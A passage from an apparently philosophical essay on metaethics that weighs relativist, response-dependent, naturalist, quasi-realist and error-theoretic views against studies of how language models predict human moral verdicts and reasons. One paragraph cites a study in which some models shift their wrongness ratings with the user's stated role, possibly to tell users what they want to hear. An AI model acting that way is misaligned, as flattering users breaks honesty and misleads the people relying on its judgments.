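| Naturalism (Railton, Jackson) | It has the natural property that fills the role of wrongness in moral thought | The feature tracks that property |
| Quasi-realism | Whatever we rightly object to in it, such as the harm to the owner | A moral judgment of our own |
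| Error theory | Nothing could | No true premise would be enough |
| Non-naturalist realism | Fundamental moral facts, together with what happened | People's moral judgments are reliable |

### Relativism and whose attitudes count

For a relativist, wrongness is a social fact, like the value of money or the rudeness of a remark. Harman held a view of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Does either moral realism or moral anti-realism explain the phenomena better*, he thought there was empirical evidence for moral facts that we create. He doubted only that anyone has moral reasons independent of their aims and goals.

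A relativist can accept the argument from prediction almost as it stands. If a feature tracks what the passengers' community forbids, it tracks what is wrong relative to that community. Relativism has more trouble with people who reject their community's standards. When nearly everyone in a society accepts slavery, the first person there to call it wrong seems to be right, but by her society's standards she is mistaken. A relativist can judge her claim by her own standards instead. But then she and a slave owner can both be right, and it is hard to see what they disagree about.

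The relativist also has to say whose attitudes count. This matters most where people disagree, as Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) show in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. One person, for example, could afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but refused because they had two children to support. To make it harder for models to rely on memory, they had a model retell each post and kept only the 7.2 per cent of retellings that no longer resembled the forum's posts. This left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human verdicts each.

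For each dilemma, the researchers asked a model for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that called the conduct acceptable. Of the ten models tested, the GPT models came closest to people, with an average gap of 25 percentage points. A mixture of models reduced this to 22. The models matched people well when at least nine in ten people agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the gap was about 30 points for the mixture and 34 for the GPT models.

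Part of this increase is arithmetic. If a share *c* of people hold the majority view and a model gives that view every time, the gap is 1 − *c*. It is 5 points when 95 per cent of people agree and 45 points when 55 per cent do. The models' answers varied more than those of such a model, though Russo and colleagues found that even the best often gave only one verdict. Asking a model the same question repeatedly may also underestimate what it has learned about disagreement, because it can give the same verdict every time even if it has learned that people are divided.

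The models' reasons were also less varied. Their ten most common values accounted for 81.6 per cent of all the values they contained, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common. Nine of the ten values were the same in both lists, but autonomy appeared about four times as often in the models' reasons as in people's.

Russo and colleagues then gave the models samples of the values people tend to mention on each topic, without revealing the verdicts. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on 300 new dilemmas it fell from 24 to 11. Samples based on the six broad concerns of Moral Foundations Theory did not help. The models needed more detailed information about people's values to predict the split, but not information about which side was right.

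For a relativist, a forum that divides evenly over the brother's tuition has no single standard. There might be one moral fact for each side, or none. A feature that gives the majority's verdict would hide this. The forum is also in English and probably reflects Western norms, so even a feature that matched its verdicts perfectly would reveal only some people's standards. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) reports that some models also change their ratings with the user's stated role. A relativist might say that these models are switching between groups' standards, but the models might instead be giving the ratings that each user is likely to want to hear.

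### What people think and what they would think

On a response-dependent theory, an act is wrong if and only if people would condemn it under suitable conditions. Colour is the usual comparison. A tomato is red if it looks red to normal observers in daylight, so someone who sees it under a green lamp can be mistaken about its colour. For morality, philosophers have proposed conditions such as being fully informed, consistent and impartial. A whole society can therefore be wrong about slavery if its members would condemn it once they understood what it did to slaves and stopped favouring themselves.

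A network learns from what people wrote in their actual conditions, and they may not have known all the relevant facts. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith 2000) gives an example in which our moral verdict changes as we learn more. We learn that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first verdict. If most writers in the training data knew only the first two facts, a network that predicts them perfectly will predict approval, whereas fully informed people would condemn the act.

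Requiring consistency can also change the answer. Suppose the passengers on the train fall into three equal groups, each with consistent views:

| | Taking property without consent is always wrong | The purse is its owner's property | Taking the purse was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second group | Yes | No, because the rich have no right to what they own | No |
| Third group | No, not from the rich | Yes | No |
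| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A network that predicts the majority's answer to each question will predict all three correctly, but the answers contradict one another, since everyone agrees that the owner did not consent. Changing any one of the three would restore consistency, and the answers alone do not determine which to change.

Researchers could get closer to idealized attitudes by recording how people revise their judgments when they learn more or notice a contradiction, and training a network to predict the revisions. But they would have to extrapolate from these modest revisions to the judgments of people who know everything relevant, and no such people exist to check the predictions against.

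A deeper problem would arise if people still disagreed under the suitable conditions, even when fully informed and consistent. A defender of response-dependence would then have to conclude that there is no fact of the matter or accept a form of relativism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some realists argue that moral disagreements mostly come from disagreements about non-moral facts. That does not obviously explain the disagreements on the forum, because everyone who commented on the brother's tuition had read the same post, though they may have imagined the missing details differently.

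Defining the conditions as those in which people judge correctly would avoid this, but the theory would then presuppose the moral facts it was supposed to account for. If the definition mentions only information and consistency, a well-informed slave trader who cares only about profit may meet it.

### The property that fills the role

Frank Jackson's naturalism also starts from ordinary moral thought. Imagine collecting its commonplaces: that theft is usually wrong, that wrong acts deserve blame, that people who think an act wrong tend to avoid it, and so on. Join them into one long sentence and replace "wrongness" throughout with the variable *W* to get *T*(*W*). Jackson's proposal is then roughly that

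wrongness = the property *W* such that *T*(*W*) is true.

If the property that fits the commonplaces about wrongness is, for example, causing suffering for gain, then wrongness is that property. Jackson means the commonplaces people would accept after long criticism and reflection, so the gap between actual and idealized attitudes affects his view too.

Jackson regards this as an analysis of what moral words mean, though not an obvious one. Railton identifies rightness with what would best serve everyone's interests, counted equally, and his claim is more like the discovery that water is H2O. On both views, people's attitudes can help determine which property "wrong" refers to without making a particular act have that property. The theft would still cause suffering for gain if everyone came to approve of it.

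A network would be more useful to this kind of naturalism than to the other theories in the table. A network that has learned how people use moral words could help researchers identify the commonplaces and the properties that might fit them. The naturalist must also claim that one property fits much better than any other, and that a feature which predicts condemnation responds to that property and not just to people's reactions.

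Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a difficulty for this approach with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose the property that fits the naturalist's definition of "wrong" is causing harm in one society and disobeying one's elders in another. People in the first society say that a harmless act of disobedience isn't wrong, and people in the second say that it is. On the naturalist's definition, they are using "wrong" for different properties and both may be speaking truly, yet they seem to disagree.

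Even people who give the same verdicts may have different properties in mind. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three human annotators and seven models answer each of 500 questions adapted from the ETHICS benchmark. The three leading models matched the annotators' majority verdict 88 to 89 per cent of the time. When annotators and models judged an act wrong, they also explained why by choosing one or more of ten principles, such as harm, honesty or justice.

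The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of principles by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. If one person chooses harm and honesty and another chooses harm and justice, the overlap is one third. For everyday moral questions, the overlap averaged 0.42 between annotators, 0.69 between the leading models, and 0.35 between annotators and models. So the models differed from people only slightly more than people differed from one another, but the models were much more like one another than people were.

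Machidon and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, and the same is true of people. Still, the results give naturalists reason for caution. If people agree that a theft is wrong but disagree about whether the harm, the dishonesty or the injustice makes it wrong, several properties may fit the commonplaces roughly equally well.

### Theories on which attitudes are not enough

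Quasi-realists such as Simon Blackburn are expressivists who try to show that they can say nearly everything realists say. They often rely on minimalism about truth, on which calling a claim true only reasserts it. Someone who condemns the theft can then say that it is "true", or "a fact", that the theft was wrong without believing in anything more. She can learn from a network that the theft caused distress, but she concludes that it was wrong because she objects to causing distress for gain. Harman's challenge doesn't threaten her view, since the moral fact doesn't have to explain anything.

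The usual objection to quasi-realism is that if it succeeds, it no longer differs from realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers one possible difference, that realists think moral properties play a fundamental part in explanations. If that is the difference, experiments could provide evidence against quasi-realism by showing that wrongness improves predictions of people's behavior even after researchers account for everyone's attitudes and every plausible non-moral cause.

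Error theorists think the feature tracks belief in a property that nothing has, like the feature that predicts whom the villagers shun. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, held that moral claims attribute to acts a power to give people reasons regardless of what they want, and that nothing has this power. Success in predicting condemnation is not evidence against his view. A stronger objection would be that ordinary moral claims do not attribute this power to acts. One could test this by checking whether people withdraw the claim that the thief acted wrongly once they accept that she had no reason, given what she wanted, to act differently. If they do not, Mackie may have misdescribed what they mean.

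For a non-naturalist realist, attitudes are at best evidence of moral facts. If people's judgments are reliable, a network that predicts them may also predict which acts are wrong, but Street and Schechter ask realists to explain this reliability. The non-naturalist can accept almost any experimental result, because we would expect a network to learn only attitudes whether or not there are moral facts beyond them. The results can therefore hardly refute the view, but they cannot support it either. The most awkward finding would be disagreement among fully informed, consistent and impartial people, since many of them would then have to be insensitive to the moral facts for no apparent reason.

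Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord apply the demand for explanation to anyone who holds moral views, including their critics. Suppose a critic thinks she is justified in believing that slavery is wrong, and also thinks that justified beliefs must be sensitive to the truth. They argue that she is then committed to thinking that the wrongness of slavery partly explains her belief. This is a good reply to someone who is confident about the moral facts but denies that they explain anything. It does not affect an error theorist, and a believer in moral facts could reject the sensitivity requirement.

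### The dispute over descriptive patterns

Jackson's naturalism needs wrong acts to have something in common that we can describe without moral words. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that they must. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) sets out the argument. People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. The best explanation of this ability is that the examples share a pattern, which learners have picked up even if they cannot state it. If wrong acts had no such pattern, it would be incredible that we use the word so consistently.

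The pattern can consist of overlapping features rather than a single shared one. Suppose that of four wrong acts, the first and second are deceptive, the second and third cause pain, and the third and fourth break promises. Each of the four is then deceptive, painful or promise-breaking. Tsu accepts that this is less trivial than a list of the four acts. But he denies that people's ability to use a word shows that such a pattern must exist, because other accounts could explain the ability equally well.

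John McDowell denies that such a pattern must exist. Even if supervenience holds, he points out, there may be no way to group together all the acts a moral word applies to without using that word or one like it. To know how to apply the word to new cases, a person may have to share the interests and feelings that give it its point. Tsu illustrates this with an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may recognize the dance as filial piety, while a foreigner who has watched many such dances still cannot see why it counts as that.

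McDowell claims only that there need not be a pattern, but Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks a concept such as cruelty cannot be reduced to a description plus an evaluation must hold that no descriptive pattern unites the things it applies to. In a passage that Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*, Roberts adds that if there were such a pattern, an outsider could learn to imitate insiders' use of the word without engaging with their evaluations, which she finds implausible.

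Language models seem to be such outsiders. They match majority verdicts on new cases about as often as people match one another, and it is doubtful that they care about cruelty. But they are not outsiders in every sense, because they learned from an enormous amount of text in which insiders praise, blame and explain themselves. McDowell could say that they picked up the evaluative outlook from this text, or at least enough of it to imitate the people who have it.

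The models' success still gives Jackson, Pettit and Smith some support. A trained network is a finite rule that computes a score *s*(*d*) from a description *d*, and "*s*(*d*) is greater than *t*" groups acts together without using a moral word. If the rule works on new cases, it is more than a list of old ones, and a compact rule that predicts new verdicts is a real pattern by Dennett's standard. Such a rule is also more useful than the function that supervenience guarantees, which both sides refuse to count as a moral principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), one reason they refuse is that such functions may include a great deal of irrelevant information.

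The network might instead group acts by how people would react to them. The acts would then share an effect on us rather than a pattern of their own, which would suit a response-dependent theory better than Jackson's. The rule might also work by comparing each new case with typical examples. Tsu cites Eleanor Rosch's finding that people take longer to recognize a penguin as a bird than they do a robin, which suggests that they rely on features of typical birds that not all birds share. A network that classified acts this way could do well on ordinary thefts and fail on unusual ones.

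Reblitz-Richardson provides some evidence about how networks combine moral considerations, from a comparison of a model's directions for dilemmas with its directions for the two moral concerns in conflict. The concerns accounted for part of each dilemma direction, 2.7 times as much as mismatched pairs of concerns did, but most of the direction was specific to the conflict. Particularists, who doubt that morality consists of general principles, may welcome this result. They hold that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, as when a joke's being funny is a reason to tell it at a party but not at a funeral.

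But considerations can interact in this way and still follow a rule. In the earlier example of the woman asked about the purse, she was blamed for saying it was hers only if she knew it was not, so the same words counted for or against her depending on what she knew. A rule with two inputs, what she said and what she knew, captured this completely.

Researchers could better test McDowell's view by training a network on text without praise, blame or moral words. They would then show it a few hundred acts labelled "X" or "not X", where "X" secretly meant "cruel", and test it on new kinds of acts. If it did as well as an ordinary network, an outsider could learn the pattern. If it failed, the evaluative words might be essential for learning it, though the network might just have had too little text. Existing networks may depend partly on such words. Liga and colleagues found that their results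 about the ten attention heads held only in part when models chose between two phrases and neither the prompt nor the answer contained an evaluative word.

Even if this succeeded, the way people use "cruel" might not match what is cruel. Väyrynen stresses that competent speakers can be wrong about which things a word applies to, so a pattern in their usage need not be the pattern in its correct applications. Naturalists might reasonably treat usage as a guide to correct application, but they would again need the premise that people are mostly right.

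Failure to find a descriptive pattern for "wrong" would not settle much either. Väyrynen argues that words such as "painful" may also resist definition in other terms, although "painful" is not an evaluative word. If so, the lack of a pattern would count against reducing wrongness to something else, but wrongness could still be a natural property that only moral words can pick out.
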